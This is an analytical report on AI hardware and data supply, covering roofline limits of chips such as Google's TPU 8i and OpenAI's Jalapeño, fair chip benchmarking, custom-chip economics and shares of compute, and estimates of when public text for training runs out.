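Large models need many chips, which have to combine partial results many times for every token. TPUs use direct links for this, and in a talk on their design, Google's Norm Jouppi said these links were 50 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Ethernet. The traditional TPU network is a 3D torus, a grid that wraps around at the edges and connects each chip to six neighbors. The torus suits training, in which chips exchange data mostly with their neighbors. But in a torus of 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away, and in a mixture-of-experts model any chip may have to send a token to any other. The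 TPU 8i's network, Boardfly, adds direct links between groups of chips to cut the longest path to seven hops.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline bound

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip can't calculate faster than its memory supplies numbers, which gives the roofline bound, as in OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*:

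speed ≤ min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists Google's specifications for the TPU 8i as 10.1 PFLOP/s at FP4 (a PFLOP is 10^15 FLOP) and 8,601 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing the compute rate by the bandwidth shows that a program must perform at least 1,174 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory to run at peak speed.

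Text generation for a single user falls far short. To produce a token, the chip reads every weight, which takes half a byte in FP4, and performs 2 FLOP with it. The intensity is 4 FLOP per byte, and the bound is

4 × 8.6 × 10^12 = 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of peak

If the chip serves B conversations at once, it reads each weight once and uses it B times, so the intensity is 4B. The intensity reaches 1,174 at about 294 conversations. With 8-bit weights, the number of conversations needed is the same if 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed.

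The table repeats the calculation for other chips. The specifications come from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) for Jalapeño, AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) for Trainium3, and Tom's Hardware for Nvidia's Rubin.

| Chip | Peak, PFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte needed for peak | Conversations needed |
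|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 (FP4) | 6.5 | 1,930 | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 (FP4) | 8.6 | 1,174 | 294 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13.4 (FP4) | 15.4 | 870 | 218 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.52 (FP8) | 4.9 | 514 | 257 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 (FP4) | 22 | 1,591 | 398 |

These counts include only weight reads. The KV cache changes them a lot, because each conversation has its own and the chip can't use one read for several conversations, as it can with weights. Suppose a TPU 8i runs Llama 3-70B in FP4 with 8,192 tokens of context per conversation. The weights take 35 GB and each cache takes 1.34 GB. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists memory capacity as a limit alongside arithmetic and bandwidth, and here memory runs out at about 188 conversations, before the 294 that the simple calculation calls for. To generate one token for each of the 188 conversations, the chip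 reads 287 GB, which takes 33 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 3 milliseconds, so even with its memory full, the chip runs at less than a tenth of its peak arithmetic speed.

In the same example, a single user could get at most 237 tokens per second. With 188 users, the total output is 24 times higher, but each user gets about 30 tokens per second, an eighth of the speed. Every inference benchmark involves this trade-off between total output and speed per user.

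A mixture-of-experts model needs many more simultaneous conversations because the chips read nearly all the experts but use only a few for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as it activates for each token, so the count rises from 294 to roughly 5,300 conversations across all the chips that hold the model.

Speculative decoding uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the large model reads its weights once for several tokens rather than once per token. Ibarra and colleagues explain that this leaves the output unchanged, because the system discards any drafted token that differs from what the large model would have produced.

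### Google's TPU 8t and 8i

In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training and inference, the TPU 8t and the TPU 8i. The roofline model explains most of the differences between them. Training passes thousands of tokens through each weight the chip reads, so arithmetic is usually the limit, and the 8t has 25% more peak compute than the 8i. The 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth and three times as much SRAM.

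The 8t keeps the torus, which joins up to 9,600 chips, and the SparseCore, a unit for irregular memory lookups. The 8i replaces the SparseCores with a unit that adds up results from different cores, which Google says cuts the delay of that operation to as little as a fifth. Either chip can do the other's job, but less efficiently.

According to Google, the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as its predecessor, Ironwood, and the 8i up to 1.8 times as much inference. Both figures are best cases, and neither compares the chip with a competitor's. Nvidia's Rubin has about three times the peak compute of either TPU, and AMD's MI455X has slightly more than Rubin, at 40 PFLOP/s. But a buyer with a fixed budget or power supply can install more of a smaller, cheaper chip, so the difference in compute per chip matters less than it seems to.

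### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, an inference-only chip it designed with the chip company Broadcom. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip.

Jalapeño's most unusual part is its memory. In a GPU, any core can reach any part of the memory through a shared system, which delays every access, and GPUs hide the delays by working on large batches. Jalapeño divides its cores and HBM into slices and gives each group of cores a fast path to its own slice. Software places the weights and KV caches so that most reads stay local, and a separate network adds up results across slices. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, also from SemiAnalysis, expect this to help most with small batches, where a GPU has too little work to hide its delays. The matrix unit is a weight-stationary systolic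 array like a TPU's, but it handles small matrices with less padding.

Factors other than memory bandwidth also limit speed. OpenAI calculated that the combined memory bandwidth of 128 Jalapeño chips would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding, but acknowledged that the real system runs well below that rate. On DeepSeek R1, a 670-billion-parameter model, OpenAI measured 700 tokens per second.

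Jalapeño's cores fetch data before they need it, and they have to wait if they fetch the wrong data. The chip's speed therefore depends heavily on its kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes how OpenAI uses Codex, its coding system, to search for the best kernel and fetching pattern for each matrix shape. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels for selected attention and expert blocks ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions written by human experts. The gain for a whole model is smaller because these blocks take up only part of its running time. If they took up 60%, making them 1.65 times faster would make the model about 1.3 times faster.

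OpenAI also used its models to design the circuits. It says the models made the matrix unit 10% smaller than a human-designed baseline, and that the team went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. Both are fast, but money, an experienced team and Broadcom's help also contributed to the speed, so the smaller matrix unit is better evidence of what AI contributed.

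### Amazon's Trainium3

Each Trainium3 chip has 2.52 PFLOP/s at FP8, 144 GB of memory and 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. AWS makes up for the chip's modest specifications by connecting 144 chips through switches into one large system. In measurements by Chen and colleagues, Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, while Nvidia's GPUs did not.

In December 2026 Amazon previewed Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip. Trainium3 processes the prompt and the second chip generates the answer, at up to 2,200 tokens per second by Amazon's own figure, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, describe it as a low-latency system that relies on SRAM. The roofline shows why Amazon would want SRAM. Amazon's figure is for its Ergo model, which activates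 55 billion parameters per token. Reading those parameters 2,200 times a second at 4 bits each takes about 60 TB/s of bandwidth for a single user, as much as the HBM of 12 Trainium3 chips can supply. Speculative decoding would reduce the bandwidth needed.

OpenAI made the opposite choice and uses one type of chip for both reading prompts and generating answers. Reading a prompt needs mostly arithmetic and generating an answer needs mostly memory bandwidth, so separate chips can each be more efficient. But the mix of work changes through the day, so with separate chips, some of the type in less demand sit idle. The KV cache also has to be moved from the chips that read the prompt to the ones that generate the answer.

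The next version, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives Amazon's targets as ten times Trainium3's compute, five times its bandwidth and twice its memory. If both compute figures use the same number format, the intensity needed for peak speed will double, and text generation will speed up by closer to five times than ten. The same article reports that Amazon's AI agents ran hundreds of power experiments in parallel, finished months of circuit work in under a week and made one important circuit 30% more efficient. The efficiency gain for the whole chip will be smaller.

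Microsoft and Meta also have their own chip programs. Microsoft's Maia runs AI models in the company's cloud. Meta's MTIA began as a chip for ranking posts and advertisements. Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that neither program had made a successful start, despite beginning much earlier than OpenAI's.

### How to make a fair comparison

Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that applications can't always reach a chip's peak specifications. It recommends small tests of single components and roofline analysis alongside tests of whole models. The whole-model tests matter most to a buyer or forecaster, but they are of little use for comparing chips unless each chip runs the same model in the same number format and at the same speed per user.

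OpenAI's results for Jalapeño show how much a comparison between chips depends on the speed per user. OpenAI ran three open models on InferenceX, a public SemiAnalysis benchmark, and compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's highest output was 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and that of Nvidia's GB300 was 11,781, a ratio of 1.7. OpenAI also reports a ratio of 104 at 169 tokens per second per user, the GB300's top speed, where the GB300 produces almost nothing per kilowatt. Both ratios are correct, but the 104 is relevant only to a product that needs that speed, and such a product could also use other fast hardware.

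The next step is to divide the delivered tokens by power and by cost, and the choice between them can reverse the ranking. The GB300 delivered more tokens per chip, about 16,500 per second against 13,700 for Jalapeño. OpenAI divided these figures by each chip's official power rating, 1,400 watts for the GB300 and 700 for Jalapeño, which put Jalapeño ahead. Power is the better denominator for a company that is short of electricity, as OpenAI is.

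These are the maker's numbers, but outsiders have checked some of them. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models answered a set of math problems about as well as on Nvidia chips, so Jalapeño's speed did not come from degrading the models. They caution that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, that the tests covered only prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and that the models were not the newest. They also note that the tested chip was an early version. The 13.4 PFLOP/s in the specifications belongs to a revision that was still in production.

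Their main objection is that Jalapeño was compared with Blackwell, which uses an older generation of memory. Jalapeño uses HBM4, as does Nvidia's Rubin, which was starting to ship at the time. Compared with Rubin's published results from July 2026, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not, which suggests that Jalapeño has more room to improve. In OpenAI's own tests, when the GB300 predicted several tokens at a time, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times. The evidence supports an advantage in energy efficiency of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times over Blackwell on short tasks, and a smaller, less certain one over Rubin.

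How much a custom chip saves depends on who is paying for it. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues tested Google's Ironwood, the predecessor of the 8i, against Nvidia's B200. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was only 5% faster per chip but delivered 50% more tokens per dollar at the price an outside lab would pay. At Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, it delivered 77% more. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's cost per token was 19% lower than the B200's at the outside price. All of these tests used FP8. Ironwood has no FP4 hardware, and Nvidia's GPUs stay ahead when they use that format.

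Trainium3 has had the most realistic test. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues replayed real sessions of coding agents, which have long contexts and many turns. They found that at every speed per user, Trainium3 delivered more per dollar than every other chip they had tested except Rubin, but it was slow to produce the first token of an answer. Amazon's engineers helped validate the experiments, but the benchmark code is public.

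Software maturity comes last in a comparison because it changes fastest. At some speeds, Jalapeño's output more than doubled in under two weeks as its kernels improved. A benchmark therefore measures a chip and its software on a particular date, and a new chip usually has more left to gain than an old one. Software also determines who can use the chip. Chen and Patel (2026) ran into bugs when they spent a couple of weeks with Trainium3. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, they judged its software to be improving quickly but far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The gap matters more for research, where people keep trying new model designs, than for serving one model to millions of users.

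### What happens when model designs change

Vahdat points out that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google has to guess years in advance what models will need. It guessed wrong with Ironwood, the first TPU with FP8 hardware. By 2026 developers were already running large open models in FP4, and Google had to wait for the next generation of TPUs to match Nvidia in that format.

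A model's dimensions carry a similar risk. According to Ibarra and colleagues, a model whose dimensions fit the TPU's array takes weeks of tuning, while one that doesn't fit needs new kernels just to reach parity. New kinds of layers take more work. The open model Qwen3.5 mixes attention with layers that keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache, and Google's engineers had to write and repeatedly rework kernels for those layers. One change raised output by 18% in one test by stopping the software from reserving memory for states that no conversation was using.

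AI-written kernels make this kind of adaptation easier. OpenAI had no code for DeepSeek's variant of attention until it began the benchmark, and with Codex it got all three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months. But kernels can't add FP4 multipliers to a finished chip or narrow a 256-wide array. Chips with small tiles and flexible memory lose less performance when model designs change, and Nvidia's customers are partly paying for that flexibility.

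Chips also influence how models are designed. On GPUs, researchers could choose the length of attention vectors based only on model quality. A lab that trains on TPUs has a reason to choose lengths that fill the array, and to avoid a design that would make a better model but run at a quarter of the speed.

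## How to estimate what custom chips add to the supply of compute

Fast chips matter to AI progress only if companies can get enough of them. Google, Amazon and OpenAI publish their chips' specifications but rarely say how many they have, so outsiders estimate the number from the companies' spending. Outsiders then have to judge how much these chips add to the total supply of compute, because custom chips compete with Nvidia's for the same factories and memory.

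### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to divide that revenue among chip models, and divides each part by an average price. The result can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so even the best-documented estimates are off by 8% to 15%.

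Google buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of it came from custom accelerators, and Google accounted for about 90% of those:

$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ $11.7 billion

Epoch estimates the price of a chip from the total cost of its components and Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch puts that margin at about 60%. Google's Ironwood costs roughly $5,000 to make, which implies a price of $5,000 ÷ 0.4 = $12,500. Epoch's median estimate is $12,000.

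Older TPUs are much cheaper and slower, so the estimate also depends on which versions Google was buying. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix of versions and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. For Amazon, Epoch had inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, largely from what it knew of the company's data centers, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

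### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, Ironwood peaks at 4,614 trillion operations per second. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion, so one Ironwood counts as 2.33 H100s.

This ignores memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 141 GB instead of 80. It also ignores number formats below 8 bits, so Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 count almost the same, even though only the B200 can speed up by switching to FP4. The total also doesn't depend on how the chips are connected. A million chips in one fast network count the same as a million in separate server rooms, even though the separated chips could not train a large model together.

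Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limiting factor, but it can be far off for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that inference capacity for AI agents' work grew 4.6× while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6×.

### Shares of the world's capacity

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of this and Google's TPUs about 18%. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, each equivalent to two-thirds of an H100, made up about 5%. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

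Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company. Roughly three quarters were TPUs and most of the rest were Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google still accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, since many of its cloud customers prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total compute, so that total overstates the compute behind Gemini.

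The TPU share has probably risen since. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than half of all the TPU capacity sold by the end of 2025. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 6 million chips in 2026, an average of 1.5 million per quarter. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these come to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents per quarter. TPU shipments were therefore about half of Nvidia's quarterly average. This comparison is rough because Nvidia's output changes from quarter to quarter and its newest chips each count for more than 2.5 H100-equivalents.

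### When designing a chip pays off

Designing a chip costs a large sum before the first one works, and the owner then saves money on each chip it would otherwise have bought:

break-even volume = fixed design cost ÷ (price of bought capacity − cost of own capacity)

Both terms in the brackets must refer to the same amount of delivered performance. Nvidia's B200 and Google's Ironwood are convenient to compare because their peak 8-bit speeds are nearly equal, and in one of the tests by Ibarra and colleagues they came within 5% of each other. Huang said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At the low end of that range, Google saves $18,000 per chip.

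The companies don't publish their design costs, so the $1 billion used here is an assumption:

$1 billion ÷ ($30,000 − $12,000) ≈ 56,000 chips

If the design cost $5 billion, break-even would be at 278,000 chips, about a third of what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Google is far past break-even on any plausible figure. A lab that needs only 20,000 chips would save just $360 million on them by designing its own, so it should probably buy existing chips instead.

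A chip's delivered performance matters more than its design cost. The table shows what happens if a $12,000 custom chip does less work than a B200 because its software is immature or the model doesn't suit it.

| Work done, relative to a B200 | Cost of matching one B200 | Saving per B200 replaced | Custom chips needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12,000 | $18,000 | 56,000 |
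| 75% | $16,000 | $14,000 | 95,000 |
| 50% | $24,000 | $6,000 | 333,000 |
| 40% | $30,000 | $0 | Never breaks even |

Nvidia can also raise the break-even volume by cutting its price. At $20,000 per B200, a custom chip of equal performance would break even at 125,000 chips instead of 56,000. The chip is also only part of a system's cost. Ironwood is 60% cheaper than a B200 in this example, but Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, puts the total cost of owning an Ironwood system at 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia server.

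Very little of the $18,000 saving comes from cheaper manufacturing. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, only $1,400 more than an Ironwood. The other $16,600 is the difference between Nvidia's markup and Broadcom's. Google's TPU program therefore mostly moves profit from Nvidia to Google, which gives Google a good reason to run it but doesn't by itself increase the number of chips made.

### Do custom chips add compute or redistribute it?

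An AI chip needs a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of HBM, and packaging that joins them on one base. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, is the standard for high-end AI chips. TSMC also makes close to 99% of the custom AI server chips of the ten largest companies in that market, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025).

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used around 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Wafers were not the main limit, because TSMC could have moved some from phones to AI. Packaging was the tightest input early in the year, when the four companies used 99% of it. Their share of packaging fell to 84% by the fourth quarter as TSMC expanded, while their share of HBM rose to 97%.

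If the supply of HBM limits chip production, a custom chip adds compute only when it provides more compute per gigabyte of HBM than the Nvidia chip it displaces. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM by value and Google 8%. Nvidia sold about 8.3 million H100-equivalents that year and Google about 2.7 million, calculated by subtracting earlier sales from the end-of-2025 totals. These figures imply that TPUs provided almost three times as much peak compute per dollar of HBM as Nvidia's chips. The real ratio is lower, perhaps about two, because Nvidia's HBM also went into many chips that it had not yet sold.

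That advantage came from the TPU v6e, the main model of 2025, which is almost as fast as an H100 but has only 32 GB of memory. When memory is scarce, chips like this can provide more training compute from the same memory supply. They are less useful for inference, so H100-equivalents overstate how much inference capacity they add.

Later custom chips lack this advantage. Ironwood has 192 GB of HBM, the same as a B200, and both provide about 1.2 H100-equivalents per 100 GB. Trainium2 provides about 0.7. When HBM is sold out, making an Ironwood instead of a B200 barely changes the world's peak compute, and making Trainium2 chips instead reduces it.

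A simple formula turns this into an estimate. Suppose custom chips make up a share s of all capacity and get k times as much compute from the scarce input as Nvidia's chips do. If the input had gone to Nvidia instead, total capacity would be lower by

s × (1 − 1/k)

The TPUs' share is 18%, so the loss is 9% if k is 2, 3% if k is 1.2, and zero if k is 1. It would be a mistake to add the full 18% to a forecast of what Nvidia alone could have supplied, unless the inputs would otherwise have gone unused.

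Without custom chips, some packaging capacity would probably have gone unused. Blackwell needs a newer version of CoWoS than TPUs and Trainium do, and in mid-2025 the newer version stayed scarce while stocks of the older one built up. Custom chips, unlike Blackwell, could use that spare capacity, although the shortage of HBM then limited them too.

Higher efficiency per watt also adds to the supply of compute when chip inputs are fixed, as long as electricity is the limit. Jalapeño produces more tokens per watt than Blackwell, so a site with a fixed grid connection can serve more users with it. This doesn't help a company that has power but can't get chips.

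Lower margins on custom chips help a company that is short of money rather than chips, since $1 billion buys about 33,000 B200s or 83,000 Ironwoods. When HBM is sold out, the company can only use the savings to outbid other buyers, which doesn't increase the supply of memory. The same is true of the better price a customer can get from Nvidia by having its own chip.

Margins may matter more over several years, because supply can grow in that time. Components for the four companies' AI chips cost about $52 billion in 2025, while Nvidia took in $111 billion of compute revenue in nine months. Buyers who avoid Nvidia's markup could pay memory makers more, which would encourage new factories. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% in two years, so some of this money is already reaching memory makers. It is hard to tell how much of it is due to custom chips,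 because Nvidia is also paying to secure supply.

Memory was still in short supply in September 2026. Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave a cautious forecast partly because the shortage could delay customers in deploying the chips they had bought. A forecaster should therefore not count Broadcom's shipments as working capacity in the same quarter.

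### Which labs use which chips

Google trains Gemini on TPUs, which shows that a leading developer can train frontier models without Nvidia. No other lab has a chip program of that age and size.

Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and has agreed to use up to a million TPUs. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips, including those at Colossus 1. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports that about 400,000 of the TPUs are Ironwoods that Broadcom sells directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion. That is $25,000 each, twice what Google pays, though the price may include racks and networking. An outside buyer evidently saves much less than the chip's owner does.

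Anthropic may eventually want that saving for itself. Tan said in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking their own data centers and chips that give them the most performance for the money. Tan is a supplier describing his customers' ambitions, so his statement is weak evidence that Anthropic will design its own chips.

OpenAI has gone further with Jalapeño, which Broadcom began shipping in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI expects large volumes in 2027 and aims to have 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029, about five times the power of its entire fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI says Nvidia remains a key partner, especially for training, but it is considering using its own designs for training too.

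An inference chip can still increase training compute indirectly. If Jalapeño took over all of OpenAI's inference, which used about half of the company's compute in 2025, the Nvidia chips available for research and training would double. In practice, growing user demand would absorb part of the gain.

### Huawei and restricted purchases

US export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, so a domestic chip can be worth making even if it costs more for the same compute. In Epoch's data, Huawei's Ascend 910C costs about $20,000 and counts as 0.77 of an H100, or $26,000 per H100-equivalent. That is twice the B200's price for the same peak compute, and no company that could freely buy Nvidia's chips would design its own at that cost. Huawei also sells Ascend chips to other Chinese companies, so they are not strictly custom accelerators.

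The controls also limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the machines needed for the densest chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, and that its flagship, the Ascend 950, has half the speed of an H100. If all 1.5 million were that fast, they would add up to 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the compute of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Somala and Bye put Huawei's total at about 4% of Nvidia's.

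Memory is another constraint. Samsung exported around 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December 2024, just before US controls on it took effect. Each Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that stockpile could supply about 1.75 million chips before running out.

Huawei plans to make up for weaker chips by connecting 8,192 of them into one system, though links between distant chips are slower. It also plans to stack processors vertically, which Somala and Bye don't expect in Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then. Even so, processors made by SMIC add to the world's supply more clearly than TPUs do, because Nvidia could not have used those wafers.

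## How to estimate the remaining supply of text, image and video data

A developer who trains with more compute also needs more data. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, data has to grow with the square root of compute, so the 5× annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures requires about 2.2× as much data each year. The amount of text people write grows far more slowly. Bengio and colleagues name data, along with energy, as a bottleneck that could slow AI progress before 2030.

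### Counting the public text

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who rewrote the paper in 2024 with new methods. They multiply the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page.

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so researchers have inferred it from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web. If Google reports 2.5 billion results for that word, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words and got a median of 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate also depends on where the counts come from, because Google's programming interface reports about twice as many results as its website.

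An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 510 trillion and an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or gibberish. From experiments on filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which makes it worth 2 to 5 times as much as a single pass. With middle values for both:

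510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion effective tokens

Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimate the supply of text at about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Effective tokens include the benefit of repeating text in training. Only about 100 trillion of them are distinct, so treating all 300 trillion as fresh text overstates the supply threefold.

The estimate has changed a lot before. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, which developers were projected to use up by 2024. It assumed that half of a good dataset had to come from books, papers and similar sources. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such datasets, which raised the estimate 5-fold. They also found that repeating data in training did little harm, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

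Private text would add more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, though the messaging figure contains a common error. They convert an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be 7.1. Meta's apps would then produce about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and the messages are split among competing companies.

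### From a stock to a date

If the stock is S, the largest training set today is D, training sets grow by a factor G each year and the stock grows at a rate g, the two meet after

t = ln(S/D) ÷ ln(G/(1 + g)) years

In 2024 the largest known training sets had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4× a year. If the stock of data is 300 trillion tokens and grows 5% a year, training sets would match it in 4.1 years, in 2028. The study's median estimate is also 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

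Because data use grows exponentially, the date when the stock runs out depends little on the stock's size, and doubling the stock delays that date by only ten months. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the usable public text, so a year of such work would delay the date by less than ten months.

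The date depends more on how many tokens developers train on per parameter. The median estimate assumes 20. With five times as many, developers would use up the stock in 2027, and with a hundred times as many, in 2025.

Using up the stock would not end progress at once, because a developer could keep the data fixed and enlarge the model. Under the corrected scaling law, the size and data penalties are nearly equal at the compute-optimal point, so an infinitely large model would remove about half of the avoidable loss. A developer with unlimited data would need about 56 times more compute to get the same improvement. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so a developer who runs out of data at any level can still gain at most the equivalent of that growth in compute, with each equal gain requiring more compute than the last.

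### Comparing the forecast with disclosed training sets

| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Predecessor of GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2025 | 23 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

The 2024 figures come from Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, the GLM figures from Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, and the last from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They imply that the largest training set grew about 1.5× a year. If it had grown 2.4× a year, it would have reached about 80 trillion tokens by the time DeepSeek used 33 trillion. If growth continued at 1.5× a year from 33 trillion, developers would reach 300 trillion effective tokens in late 2031.

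All five models have openly available weights, and their developers have less compute than OpenAI or Google, which don't disclose token counts. For those companies, compute gives a rough guide. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. If k is the number of tokens per parameter, C = 6ND gives

D = √(k × C ÷ 6)

With k = 20, the estimate is 56 trillion tokens. With k = 200, close to the ratio for Llama 3-70B, it is 177 trillion, more than all the distinct usable text on the public web. If data then grows 2.2× a year, the largest runs will reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028 with k = 20 and in spring 2027 with k = 200. Both token estimates are too high if post-training took much of the compute, since the calculation treats all of it as pretraining. The disclosed datasets therefore neither refute the 2024 forecast nor confirm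 it for the leading labs.

Token counts also differ in whether they include repeats. Our World in Data (2026) defines dataset size as the number of distinct items, counting each once no matter how often the model sees it. A developer who reports training "on 33 trillion tokens" may mean the total number processed, including repeats and synthetic text.

### What a repeated token is worth

The 300-trillion estimate applies the same range of multipliers for repetition to every model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how the benefit changes with the size of the model and the dataset. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, an open collection of training text, and added up to 120 billion derived tokens, which were either repeats or paraphrases. Their Compute-Data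 scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. The token effectiveness η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, from 1 (just as good) to 0 (worthless). It depends on the ratio r = D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra passes:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

R* is a ceiling. However many derived tokens a developer adds, together they never do more than R* × D fresh tokens would.

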